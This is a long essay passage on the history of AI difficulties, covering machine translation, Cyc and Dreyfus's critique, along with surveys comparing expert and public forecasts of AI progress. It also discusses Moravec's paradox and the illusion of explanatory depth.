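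Machine translation began with the simple idea that a program could look up each word or phrase in a dictionary and print the equivalent in the other language. Anthony Oettinger of Harvard built a mechanical dictionary in 1954, and the first results convinced many researchers that a working system was close. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, another researcher in the field, whom Dreyfus quotes, later explained why they were wrong. They had quickly solved many problems, but those were the easy ones, and the "few" left over were very hard.

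Bar-Hillel's best-known example is a short story about a boy looking for his toy box. When he finds it, the reader learns that "the box was in the pen". In English a "pen" can be something to write with or an enclosure for small children, and most other languages need different words for the two. A dictionary lists both meanings but gives no way to choose between them, and grammar doesn't help because "pen" is a noun either way. Every reader knows enough about the sizes of things to choose the enclosure at once, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen.

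Adding grammar made ambiguity a bigger problem. People notice only one or two readings of a sentence, but when Oettinger examined programs that listed every grammatical structure a sentence could have, he found far more legitimate readings than anyone had expected, in both English and Russian.

Bar-Hillel considered giving translation programs the knowledge they lacked in the form of a universal encyclopedia, but dismissed the idea as "utterly chimerical" because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Dreyfus added that even if somebody could store all the facts, no machine could search them every time it met an ambiguous word. A translation program with that knowledge would therefore face the same explosion in search as the General Problem Solver (GPS).

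By 1964 five American government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation research. In 1966 an advisory committee, ALPAC, told them that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. The government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects, according to a textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes. Needham thought people were too quick to dismiss the intellectual work along with the technology. Translation researchers knew in the mid-1950s that a program can't finish analysing a sentence's grammar before it starts on the meaning, but in 1972 Sutherland presented this as a recent insight from AI.

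### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, an American AI researcher, began the Cyc project in 1984 to build an encyclopedia of common sense. He worked at a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan's plans for intelligent computers. His staff wrote down, in a formal logical language, facts too obvious for ordinary encyclopedias to include, such as that people stay dead once they die, or that a container has to be bigger than what goes in it. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually have enough common sense to read ordinary text and learn the rest from it.

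Lenat planned for Cyc to take about ten years and a few hundred person-years of work. It was still running when he died in 2023, and by then it had taken well over a thousand person-years. Its knowledge base grew to millions of entries and found some commercial uses, but Cyc never became able to educate itself by reading. It is the most determined attempt anyone has made to write common sense down by hand, and its results support Bar-Hillel's doubts much better than Lenat's plan, though they don't prove that the task is impossible.

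### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

By the time ALPAC reported, Dreyfus had already argued that all these difficulties had a common source. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, had hired him as a philosophical consultant to evaluate the AI work that Newell and Simon led there (Brey, 2001). He found the same pattern in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Researchers had a dramatic early success with simple tasks, or did complex tasks badly, and then made less and less progress for their effort.

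The optimists saw each success as a step toward general AI. The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first person to climb a tree had made tangible progress toward reaching the moon. Mistaking success on a simple case for a first step toward solving the full problem became known as the first-step fallacy. A 1982 *Fortune* article quoted by Muehlhauser used the term and said that researchers who tried to take the next step usually ran into the combinatorial explosion.

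A small success can of course lead to a larger one, so Dreyfus needed a reason to think that these would not. His was that people avoid the search altogether, by three means that he thought programs lacked:

- *Fringe consciousness.* A chess player whose thoughts Newell and Simon recorded began by noticing that a rook was undefended. He did not check every piece in turn. Dreyfus argued that cues from all over the board, which the player never considers one by one, draw attention to a promising area, and that deliberate calculation starts only then.
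- *Telling the essential from the inessential.* People see which features of a problem matter before they start working on it.
- *Tolerance of ambiguity.* "Stand near me" means one distance to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at a nuclear test site. People settle the meaning as far as the situation requires and no further.

Dreyfus's best evidence came from a version of GPS that could plan. It first solved a simplified form of a logic problem, ignoring the operators that make only small changes to an expression, and then used the answer as a guide to the full problem. But Newell, Shaw and Simon had themselves sorted the twelve operators into eight essential and four inessential ones before the program ran. Dreyfus pointed out that this sorting was the part of the task that needed insight. The objection also applies to SHRDLU's ready-made table and to the chess formula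 that Lighthill described.

Muehlhauser, who expected to be unimpressed, judged that Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus was right that successes with hand-written rules would not add up to general intelligence, and he was right to ask how much of the work the programmers had done in advance. He also provided a useful check on the publicity by reporting, while other academics were praising machine chess, that Newell, Shaw and Simon's program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

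Dreyfus overstated how permanent the obstacles were. In 1965 he wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess, but by Lighthill's account programs were playing at experienced amateur level seven years later. Deep Blue later beat the world champion mainly by examining enormous numbers of positions, the kind of search Dreyfus thought would fail in chess. McCarthy shared part of this error, since he expected master-level play to require programs to recognise general patterns on the board.

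Dreyfus's broadest claim was about digital computers themselves. In his own summary, he wrote that significant progress in two of his four types of intelligent activity "must await computers of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only existing prototype. Muehlhauser is therefore too generous in reading him as meaning only that digital computers could not do these things with the programming techniques of the time. Dreyfus agreed with Bar-Hillel that a translating machine would have to learn about the world, but he ruled this out too, arguing that learning a language already requires the abilities that machines lack.

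Most of the field ignored the report or attacked it. Newell and Simon criticised it vigorously. In a long and hostile reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert accused Dreyfus of believing that no algorithm existed because he couldn't imagine one. That is a fair criticism of the claim about computers in general, but it doesn't address the observation that existing programs had stopped improving. Muehlhauser found that researchers who did respond often misrepresented what Dreyfus had written.

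### How present systems got past these obstacles

The combinatorial explosion is a fact of arithmetic, so nobody has removed it, but programs can now learn their heuristics. AlphaZero, a program the company DeepMind announced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess and played against itself. A neural network, a system of many simple connected units, learned from those games which moves were worth examining and how good each position was. AlphaZero still searched, but it examined far fewer positions than conventional chess programs. Sutherland had seen no solution to this problem, and AlphaZero solved it for games with fixed rules and a clear winner.

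Language models acquire background knowledge by learning to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of writing, including much about the world that nobody has stated as a rule. Current models correctly translate the story about the box in the pen, although no programmer told them the size of a playpen. They also produce false statements fluently, so their knowledge is less dependable than the entries in Cyc, but it covers far more. Bar-Hillel was right that translation needed machines that learn, but he was wrong that no imaginable program could choose the right meaning of "pen".

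Both solutions replace something people wrote by hand with something a machine learned from examples, on computers far more powerful than those of the 1960s. They also run on ordinary digital hardware, contrary to what Dreyfus expected. Chauvet (2018) argued in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* that AI's dramatic successes had given way to unexpected difficulties about every thirty years, and that a third round of criticism was beginning. So far, AI capabilities have not stagnated.

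Progress on artificial worlds is harder to judge. Language models can discuss almost any subject, while SHRDLU could discuss only a table of blocks. Yet many of the tests on which language models improve fastest are also closed worlds, such as the games in ARC-AGI-3, which have fixed rules and definite goals. A model that masters these games has learned something that GPS and SHRDLU could not, but finding out how much of this carries over to work without fixed rules requires testing models on that work.

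## Do outsiders really expect faster progress than researchers do?

People who say that general AI "shouldn't be that hard" seem to expect it sooner than the researchers trying to build it do. At the start, the field's founders were the optimists, but by 1972 most researchers had become more cautious. Members of the public surveyed in 2017 and 2018 expected human-level machines to arrive decades sooner than researchers did. But since 2025, the American public has expected slower progress than experts have on most of the questions put to both.

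### Predictions that people volunteered

The best-known comparison of the two groups is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). It uses 257 predictions about AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had collected from publications since 1950. Ninety-five of these gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong converted each to a single year, using the midpoint for ranges. The paper classifies 62 as expert predictions and 33 as predictions by journalists, writers and other non-experts.

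Expert and non-expert predictions looked almost identical. Thirty-four per cent of the expert predictions and 39 per cent of the non-expert ones put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, and 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no indication that expertise improved these forecasts.

This result comes from a spreadsheet error. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) pointed out that the published data had no column for whether a person was an expert. One column recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and 62 predictions in it were labelled "expert authority". That label apparently covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts, so an expert who argued from a model was counted as a non-expert. I. J. Good and Hans Moravec were counted as both experts and non-experts. Brad Darrach, the journalist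 behind the disputed Minsky quotation, was counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge the mistake.

AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting run by Katja Grace, sorted the same collection by occupation. The median dates below come from its *Group Differences in AI Predictions* and cover predictions made since 2000. Armstrong calculated the percentages in reply to Grace.

| Who made the prediction | Median date | 10–25 years away | Over 75 years away |
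|---|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

Among outsiders, futurists expected human-level AI twenty years earlier than most AI researchers did, and the rest expected it fifty years later than those researchers. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact gaps are unreliable, but the groups clearly differ.

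The collection also can't show what outsiders in general expect, because it includes only people who chose to publish a date. Sceptics are probably under-represented, as in the early forecasts. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* reports that people who volunteer predictions give earlier dates than people surveyed more randomly. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* estimates that volunteering moves the median earlier by less than a decade, and that sampling from optimistic groups, such as people who chose a career in AGI, moves it earlier by about two decades.

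### What surveys found in 2017 and 2018

Toby Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked experts and non-experts when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that a computer could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The experts had published at selective AI or robotics conferences or were senior members of a robotics society. The non-experts were 548 readers of a news article on the website The Conversation.

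| Median answers | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| 101 robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Non-experts | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The typical reader was 90 per cent sure that such a machine would exist by the date the typical AI expert gave it a 50 per cent chance. This is the clearest support for the idea that outsiders expect faster progress. But these readers were not typical members of the public. They had chosen to take a survey on the subject just after reading an article about a program that beat top poker players and about how many jobs machines might take over.

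A year later, the governance research group GovAI surveyed 2,000 Americans. The median respondent saw a 54 per cent chance of human-level machines within ten years, according to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*. When GovAI combined the answers using the method AI Impacts had used for researchers, the public's forecast reached a 50 per cent chance in 2026, compared with 2061 for researchers surveyed in 2016.

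Part of that 35-year gap may come from differing definitions. GovAI asked about machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. The researchers surveyed in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had considered machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is much harder. GovAI doubted that this difference explained so large a gap, and cited a pilot survey that it said had used the researchers' definition. But the wording it reprints from the pilot describes a computer with "the intelligence of an average human being", so the pilot doesn't show how much the definitions mattered.

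The wording of a question can move these dates by decades. In the same 2016 survey, some researchers estimated when machines could do every task, and others estimated when machines could take over every occupation. The survey's organisers considered the two questions logically similar, but the median answers were 2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations, according to *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander's essay on how well AI forecasts have done.

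Forecasts also depend on which experts are surveyed. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) and found a 50 per cent date of around 2040 to 2050. Walsh noticed that these dates were closest to those of his non-experts, and thought this was because the largest group, 72 of the 170 respondents, came from a conference on AGI. People who work directly on general intelligence seem to share the public's optimism, unlike specialists in a single task such as reading mammograms.

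By 2023 the public's dates looked even earlier, though they are hard to interpret. The median American adult in Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* expected AGI in two years and human-level AI in five. The survey defined neither term, and many respondents must have thought AGI meant something less than human-level AI, since they expected it sooner.

### The public now expects less

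In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a regular survey of more than 300 experts and 1,400 members of the American public. According to *Introducing LEAP*, a summary of the first three rounds, the public predicted less AI progress than the experts in 71 per cent of comparisons and more in 21 per cent. For example, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20 per cent of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the public expected 12 per cent.

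The groups also differed on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Twenty-three per cent of experts, but only 6 per cent of the public, thought AI would master it by the end of 2030. The Chinese technology publication QbitAI reported that Epoch AI, the research group that developed the set, declared in September 2026 that models had saturated the hardest tier, meaning that this tier was no longer useful for telling the best models apart.

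The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the most direct recent comparison, based on answers from April and May. It uses a measure from METR, which tests AI models. METR rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert, then finds the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. The median superforecaster expected a model to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037.

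The forecasts for shorter tasks were much closer together. The median member of the public expected a model to manage 3-hour tasks by the end of 2026, while the median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May 2026, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's end-of-year forecast and close to the other two.

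These results don't prove that public opinion has changed, because nobody seems to have asked the public the same question in both 2018 and 2026. The earlier surveys were about human-level machines in general, while most of the institute's questions are about particular tests, products and uses. Someone can believe that a thinking machine is coming soon and still give a low figure for a mathematics test they have never heard of. The institute's 2026 report gives median AGI dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives this century, but gives no date for the public.

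But unfamiliar tests can't be the whole explanation. When the institute asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies, the public gave lower ratings than the other two groups. It also barely changed its rating over nine months, while superforecasters raised theirs substantially. The public sample consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier studies, though the institute weights their answers to match the national population.

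### Experts have often expected too little

Researchers looked sensible in 2017 for expecting slower progress than the public did, but since 2021 their caution has often made their forecasts too low, at least for test results.

In the 2016 survey, 352 machine learning researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. Alexander graded their answers in 2023 and found that the median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, AI had advanced more slowly than the researchers expected in games and robotics, and more quickly in language and programming. The forecasts were unbiased on average only because these errors cancelled out.

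AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022. By Alexander's count, AI reached nine milestones earlier than the new median dates and none later. But none of the forecasts could yet have proved too optimistic in 2023, because the earliest date the researchers gave for any milestone was 2024.

Other details of the survey are harder to excuse. Eight of the nine milestones came so early that the researchers had given them less than a 10 per cent chance of happening by then. Models had already reached three of the nine before the survey began. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, reached five more, which researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem and give much the same number whenever anyone asks. His evidence is that the forecast date for the typical milestone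 moved three years later in the six years between the surveys.

Planned Obsolescence also describes a 2021 contest in which superforecasters predicted scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions on academic and professional subjects, and MATH, a set of questions from high-school competitions.

| Test | Best score when the contest began | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
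| MATH | about 7% | about 13% | 50% |

Jacob Steinhardt, the machine learning professor who organised the contest, had expected even less progress on MATH than the superforecasters did, and he thought most of his colleagues would have expected less still. So on that test, outsiders who were good at forecasting expected faster progress than researchers did, and were closer to the actual result. Steinhardt's next forecasts for the two tests, made in mid-2022 for July 2023, were close to the results.

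Experts made the same kind of mistake in late 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a hard programming test, in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that the test had only 15 problems at the time, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had together already solved three. The forecast was still about five years too slow, but the advance was smaller than it looks in percentages.

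*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyzed forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. Prieto found no overall bias across the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters expected too little progress on AI benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto warned that some of these measures are poor guides to AI progress. One was the power of the world's largest supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations.

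Forecasters have also sometimes decided that AGI was further away than they had thought. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks people who have each published several forecasts. During 2025, only one of them, Benjamin Todd, moved his date earlier. Others, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the forecasting group AI Futures, moved theirs later. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised a forecast moved it earlier. Their dates have followed recent AI news fairly closely, so a single year's change is weak evidence about the longer trend.

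### Hardly anyone forecasts ideas

Almost all of these forecasts concern capability progress, so they don't show how quickly anyone expected new ideas to come.

The researchers who created MATH did make a forecast about ideas, writing in 2021 that, if trends continued, substantial progress on the test would need better algorithms as well as larger models. Google's Minerva, which reached 50 per cent the next year, was a large language model with extra training on mathematical text. Its developers also had it write out its working and took the most common of many answers. These techniques helped, but they were modest additions to an existing method.

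The nearest thing to a survey of conceptual progress is an informal poll by Robin Hanson, an economist who was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. He asked people with about twenty years in a field how much of the distance to human-level ability the field had covered in that time (Hanson 2012, *AI Progress Estimate*). He told them to judge the field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, so that they wouldn't count only the areas that had gone well. He kept adding answers until 2017.

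Most of the roughly 15 respondents said their field had come 10 per cent or less of the way to human-level ability in twenty years. Melanie Mitchell gave 5 per cent for reasoning by analogy, Murray Shanahan gave 10 per cent for representing knowledge, and Aaron Dollar gave less than 1 per cent for robotic grasping. Claire Cardie gave a higher figure, 20 per cent, for language. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. A field that covers 5 to 10 per cent of the distance every twenty years would need another 180 to 380 years to cover the rest.

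The poll has serious limits as a measure of progress on ideas because respondents estimated how close systems had come to human ability, which again measures capability. Hanson came closest to judging ideas when he discussed his own field, reasoning with probabilities. He thought progress there had slowed over thirty years because Judea Pearl's 1988 book, which set out Bayesian networks, had been such a big advance.

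Even as a measure of capability, the percentages are unreliable, because nobody knows how much progress is needed in total. Three people in the poll work on constraint satisfaction, which means finding choices that obey a set of rules, as in making a timetable. Boi Faltings and Henry Kautz both said that programs had already reached human level twenty years earlier, while Francesca Rossi said the field had come 10 per cent of the way and was slowing down.

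The answers are also hard to extrapolate from. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* points out that a system might count as AGI before most subfields reach human level, and that some necessary subfields may not exist yet. Extrapolating also assumes that each subfield advances separately and at a steady rate. Language models have since improved translation, question answering and programming together, which a linear projection from Cardie's answer would not have predicted.

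Armstrong and Sotala suggest that better data are scarce because people can estimate how long a project will take when it mainly needs work and money, but have little to go on when it needs an insight nobody has had. Mathematicians rarely say when someone will solve a famous open problem, even though they can state the problem exactly. AI researchers would also have to guess what the missing ideas are. Some surveys ask whether scaling alone will be enough for AGI, but the answers don't show how quickly people expect new ideas to arrive.

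### Which outsiders fit the description

In GovAI's survey, the 195 people with degrees in computer science or engineering expected slower progress than the rest of the public, but still much faster progress than researchers did. Their median answer was a 50 per cent chance of human-level machines by 2028 and 73 per cent by 2068, compared with 54 and 88 per cent for everyone else. A few of them may not have been outsiders, because a degree doesn't show whether somebody has built an AI system.

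Professionals who follow AI without building it seem to expect much the same progress as the people who build it. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts include 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. When the institute compared their forecasts with those of computer scientists and people in the AI industry, only 7.8 per cent of the comparisons showed a significant difference, about what chance would produce. Many of the institute's experts are outsiders who have never built an AI system, so its results are better evidence about informed people than about AI researchers.

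The people who expect the fastest progress run AI companies. *Introducing LEAP* quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the same month that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term. Their dates are about two decades earlier than the expert panel's median for AGI. Both men are insiders, though they also have commercial reasons to sound confident.

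The claim that outsiders expect faster progress therefore holds best for the public in 2017 and 2018, when people were asked about human-level machines in general. It doesn't hold for most specific capabilities in 2025 and 2026, where the public expects less progress than experts do, and experts have often underestimated progress themselves. Nobody appears to have asked both groups how soon new ideas will arrive, so we don't know whether outsiders expect them sooner than researchers do.

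## Why do people misjudge which abilities are hard to build?

Forecasting when machines will be able to do something requires a guess at how hard it is to build. Researchers, as much as outsiders, have based that guess on how hard the task is for a person. Chess and algebra therefore seemed to be the difficult parts of intelligence, and seeing hardly counted as thinking. This helps explain why Seymour Papert's plan for the Summer Vision Project allowed only about a month to get from toy blocks to household objects.

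### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Moravec's paradox is the general observation that abilities people find effortless, such as seeing and walking, have been harder to build than ones they find difficult.

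*Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984) describes the robots from which Moravec learned this. The Stanford Cart used a television camera to find its way around obstacles, and a remote mainframe did the calculations. It paused for about 15 minutes before each one-metre move, so it took five hours to cross a large room, while an average computer of the time could add a million large numbers in a second. Moravec also describes Shakey, whose designers cared mainly about planning with logic and left seeing and steering mostly to staff engineers and undergraduates. Shakey needed about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a simple scene.

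His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been developing senses and muscle control for a billion years. Common-sense reasoning has had perhaps a million, and deep abstract thought only a few thousand, so he called it "little more than a parlor trick". (His 1988 book gave it up to 100,000 years.) Natural selection has had time to make the old abilities very efficient, and they use large parts of the nervous system. We also use them without noticing. A person doing a sum on paper is aware of carrying the one, but not of finding the digits on the page or guiding the pencil. People who try to understand intelligence by introspection therefore report the recent, deliberate part and leave out most of the unconscious processes it depends on.

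Marvin Minsky thought so too, writing that "in general, we're least aware of what our minds do best." *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes him alongside Moravec's explanation.

People are slow at arithmetic because evolution organised their neurons for other work. Moravec calculated that a hundred-millionth of the brain's neurons, rewired as an adding circuit, could add a thousand numbers a second. How hard people find arithmetic is therefore a poor measure of how much computation it needs.

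Moravec thought the main obstacle to machine vision and movement was that computers were too slow. He estimated that human vision does the equivalent of 10,000 simple retinal operations a second, while a typical computer took two minutes to do one. He calculated that human vision was 100,000 times faster, but he had converted 10,000 operations a second to 3 million an hour instead of 36 million. The correct ratio was over a million. Fixing the error would have moved his forecast by less than four years, because he expected computers to become a thousand times faster every decade. He predicted fair perceptual and motor skills within ten years and human equivalence in twenty.

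Even Moravec, who had explained why robots are hard to build, expected useful ones too early. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he conceded "one big exception" to the success of his near-term projections from 1988, which was that there were still no mobile robots to help around the house. Several companies had developed robots that followed prearranged paths, but the robots attracted no customers and the companies failed. He had since revised his predictions and was pursuing a business plan in line with them.

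### Are the examples chosen to fit?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argued in January 2026 that nobody has ever tested the paradox. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he describes what a test would need: a sample of tasks, each with a measure of how hard it is for people and for machines. The difficulty is deciding which tasks to include. These are some of his examples:

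| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Telling how bright an image is; tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers solve thousands of problems like tic-tac-toe without anyone noticing, and researchers rarely discuss problems on which they have made no progress. Researchers pay most attention to tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines, like soccer, or the reverse, like web search. Anyone who generalises from those tasks will see a paradox, whether or not the pattern holds for tasks as a whole.

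The essay *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* (the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind) makes a similar objection. It concludes that a task's difficulty for humans and its difficulty for machines are not opposites but are "just not particularly aligned at all". Not everyone in the field accepted the paradox when the idea was new. Newell (1982), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, called it a "myth" that higher reasoning was relatively easy to automate and recognition very difficult.

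These are good objections to treating the paradox as a law, but they don't justify the outsider's reasoning. If the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated, the fact that people find something easy is still no evidence that it will be easy to build.

The paradox has also explained old results better than it has predicted new ones. In mid-2021 Mitchell listed conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and translation between hundreds of languages among the things that had turned out relatively easy. Translation had looked hopeless to the American government's advisers in 1966. Conversation stopped looking like one of the hardest challenges about eighteen months after Mitchell's list, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. People have since used the evolutionary explanation to account for that success too, arguing that language is a recent skill. Because the explanation can fit conversation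 being either hard or easy, it gives little help in predicting which.

Narayanan also doubts that reasoning was ever easy for machines. Moravec admired STRIPS, the program that planned for Shakey by combining simple actions, keeping track of what each one required and changed. Programs like this worked in narrow worlds with complete rules but broke down elsewhere, because reasoning about the real world takes common sense, which is itself one of the hard abilities according to the paradox. Narayanan suspects there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could have without the older abilities underneath.

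If Narayanan is right, many researchers rely too heavily on Moravec's paradox. They think of reasoning as the easy part, so they expect machines soon to be superhuman at science or at running a company, and they assume that robots will stay clumsy. Narayanan thinks neither expectation is reliable. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012, and robotics could improve in the same way.

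### A version that makes predictions

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to make the evolutionary explanation more precise. He began by pointing out that people struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around every cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but didn't match people on the photographs until the 2010s.

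An ability's age alone can't explain how hard it is to copy. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil therefore added the condition that being better at the ability must have helped an animal survive and reproduce. Sight and movement meet this condition, but he argued that communication mostly doesn't, because being good at it gives an animal little advantage when every other member of its species is bad at it.

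He also suggested a way to identify the abilities that evolution has optimized most. People should differ little in them, just as they differ little in how much food they need. People tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers exceed everyone else, so an ability that nearly everyone has looks easy. In the 2025 podcast *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil and Barnett applied this to chess. Improving programs from club player to world champion level required roughly a 100,000-fold increase in computing power and software efficiency combined. Barnett contrasted chess with assembling IKEA furniture, which most people can do and few do exceptionally well.

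A reader of Erdil's essay offered the simpler explanation that walking feels easy because nobody remembers learning it. He added that hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast, however much they trained. Another reader replied that evolution didn't select for gymnastics. The fastest marathon takes about two hours, and an ordinary thirty-year-old could walk the distance in about nine. But having 4.5 times as long to think would not help that person beat a chess champion.

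One advantage of Erdil's theory is that he used it to make predictions. In December 2024 he predicted that AI would automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, and writing, music and digital art before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. AI has since improved very quickly at mathematics and programming. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and by September 2026 models had saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Household robots that can do general chores are still not an ordinary product.

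This is a modest success, since models were already improving fast at mathematics and programming when he wrote. The theory was also poor at predicting when abilities would arrive. Erdil said in the podcast that in 2023 he had expected an Olympiad gold medal to take about twice as long as seemed likely by the time of the recording.

The longer record fits the evolutionary account less well. Seeing is far older than mathematics, so machines should have taken longer to match people at it. But they matched people at finding objects in photographs in the 2010s, years before they could win medals at mathematics. Driving is another awkward case, since it relies on perception and control. Mitchell noted that Elon Musk's 2019 promise of a million self-driving cars within a year failed. By January 2026, according to Narayanan's AI as Normal Technology essay, self-driving cars were on the road and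 already much safer than human drivers.

How hard an ability is to build may depend partly on the supply of examples and feedback. Narayanan suggests that AI becomes very good at chess because a program can find out immediately who won, whereas no one can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately. Erdil likewise expected tasks to be automated earlier when a system could train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. The internet supplied huge amounts of text and photographs, and a computer can check many mathematical answers. But a robot learning to load a dishwasher has to risk breaking real plates or practise in a simulation that may be wrong. This explanation seems to fit the order in which AI gained abilities better than evolutionary age does, though it too is easier to give in hindsight.

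### Why "planning" feels like a design

Moravec's paradox is about abilities people have without knowing how they work. Psychologists have found a related error about things people believe they can explain. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday objects, then made them explain a few. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
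2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, saying how each step caused the next.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People rated their understanding of how things work lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta), so the illusion is hard to explain as ordinary boastfulness. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) also studied the illusion in children, with 48 participants from each of three school grades.

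Psychologists have reported the illusion in experts as well as novices. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, thinks scientists' and laypeople's explanations may be similarly patchy. He argues that science works anyway because scientists learn to draw on what others understand.

One possible cause is that "How does this work?" can be a question about what a device does and how to use it, or about how its parts produce that behaviour. Someone pairing a phone with a speaker usually wants to know which buttons to press, not how the radio waves work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* argues that people may mistake the first kind of understanding, which is functional, for the second, which is mechanistic.

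People also mistake a description of what planning does for a way to build it. A planner works out where each action would lead and picks the sequence that ends best. This resembles a mechanism because it has steps, but anyone building a planner still has to decide what counts as an action, which facts about the world to track, where the predictions come from and when to stop looking ahead. Readers may not notice that these decisions are missing because they plan their own days without making them.

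In a 1984 essay, Moravec gave the example of telling a robot called Uranus to go down the hall to the third door, find a cup and bring it back. He wrote a program for this task, which he called a caricature. It is about twenty lines long and easy to follow. The robot follows the wall, counts doors until it reaches the third, opens the door if it's closed, looks for the cup, picks it up and returns.

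He then described how the robot would fail. Its door recogniser misses the second door, which has posters on it and is poorly lit. The robot counts the third door as the second, continues to the fourth, and drives towards a stairwell. The plan is sound, but the robot fails at a step that took a single line to write. The steps "look for the cup" and "pick it up" are at least as hard.

Asking people to explain "look for the cup" step by step would probably make them less confident that they understand it, as it did with zippers. This is an extrapolation, since Rozenblit and Keil tested household objects rather than parts of AI systems. Chatbots may make this overconfidence worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI, and may mistake a shallow answer for a deep one.

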